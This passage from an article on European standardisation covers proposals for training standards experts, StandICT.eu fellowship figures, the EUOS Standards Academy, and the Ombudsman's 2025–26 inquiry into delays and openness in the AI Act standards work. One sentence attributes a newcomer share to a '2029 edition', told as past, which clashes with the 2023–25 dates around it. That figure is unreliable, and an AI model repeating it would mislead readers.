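- counting standards work in academic promotion;
- teaching standards as a module within other courses, such as one on the Internet of Things;
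- bringing in professionals from industry as teachers;
- planning 10 to 15 years ahead for the number of experts Europe will need.

They also wanted engineers to test prototypes before standardising a technology. On AI, they proposed standards for datasets and pre-trained models, and suggested judging a model more by its results than by how its developer built it. But they also asked for transparency about training data and code, which are part of how a model is built. The report collects suggestions from many participants and does not resolve this tension.

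The report's diagnosis is plausible, but it gives no figures for the retirements or the fall in student numbers. StandICT.eu's records offer some indirect support. In the first call of the 2023–25 edition, 70% of the fellows had already held a grant from the project, which suggests the project relied heavily on established contacts. The share of newcomers rose to 49% in the second call of the 2029 edition.

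EUOS's own response was the Standards Academy, chaired by Brian McAuliffe of HP, with Walshe as a member. Its plans included teaching modules for students and a library of material for beginners. But the first version only directed people to other organisations' courses and documents, according to the project's report to the Commission. The 2023–25 edition added the partners' own material and a mentoring scheme that paired newcomers with experts.

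### Delays and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Europe's AI standards have been delayed, and critics have questioned the openness of the process, though neither problem is a criticism of Walshe. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not see its members' affiliations or its minutes. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the Commission's role that September. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it was concerned by the delay to the AI Act standards, had urged CEN and CENELEC to act, and might issue guidance to fill the gap. None of the standards then had the Official Journal reference needed for a presumption of conformity. The Commission accepted that it must monitor the work and review the finished standards, but said it could not write their technical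 content. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, though it had no official data on their affiliations. Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration but encouraging the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026).
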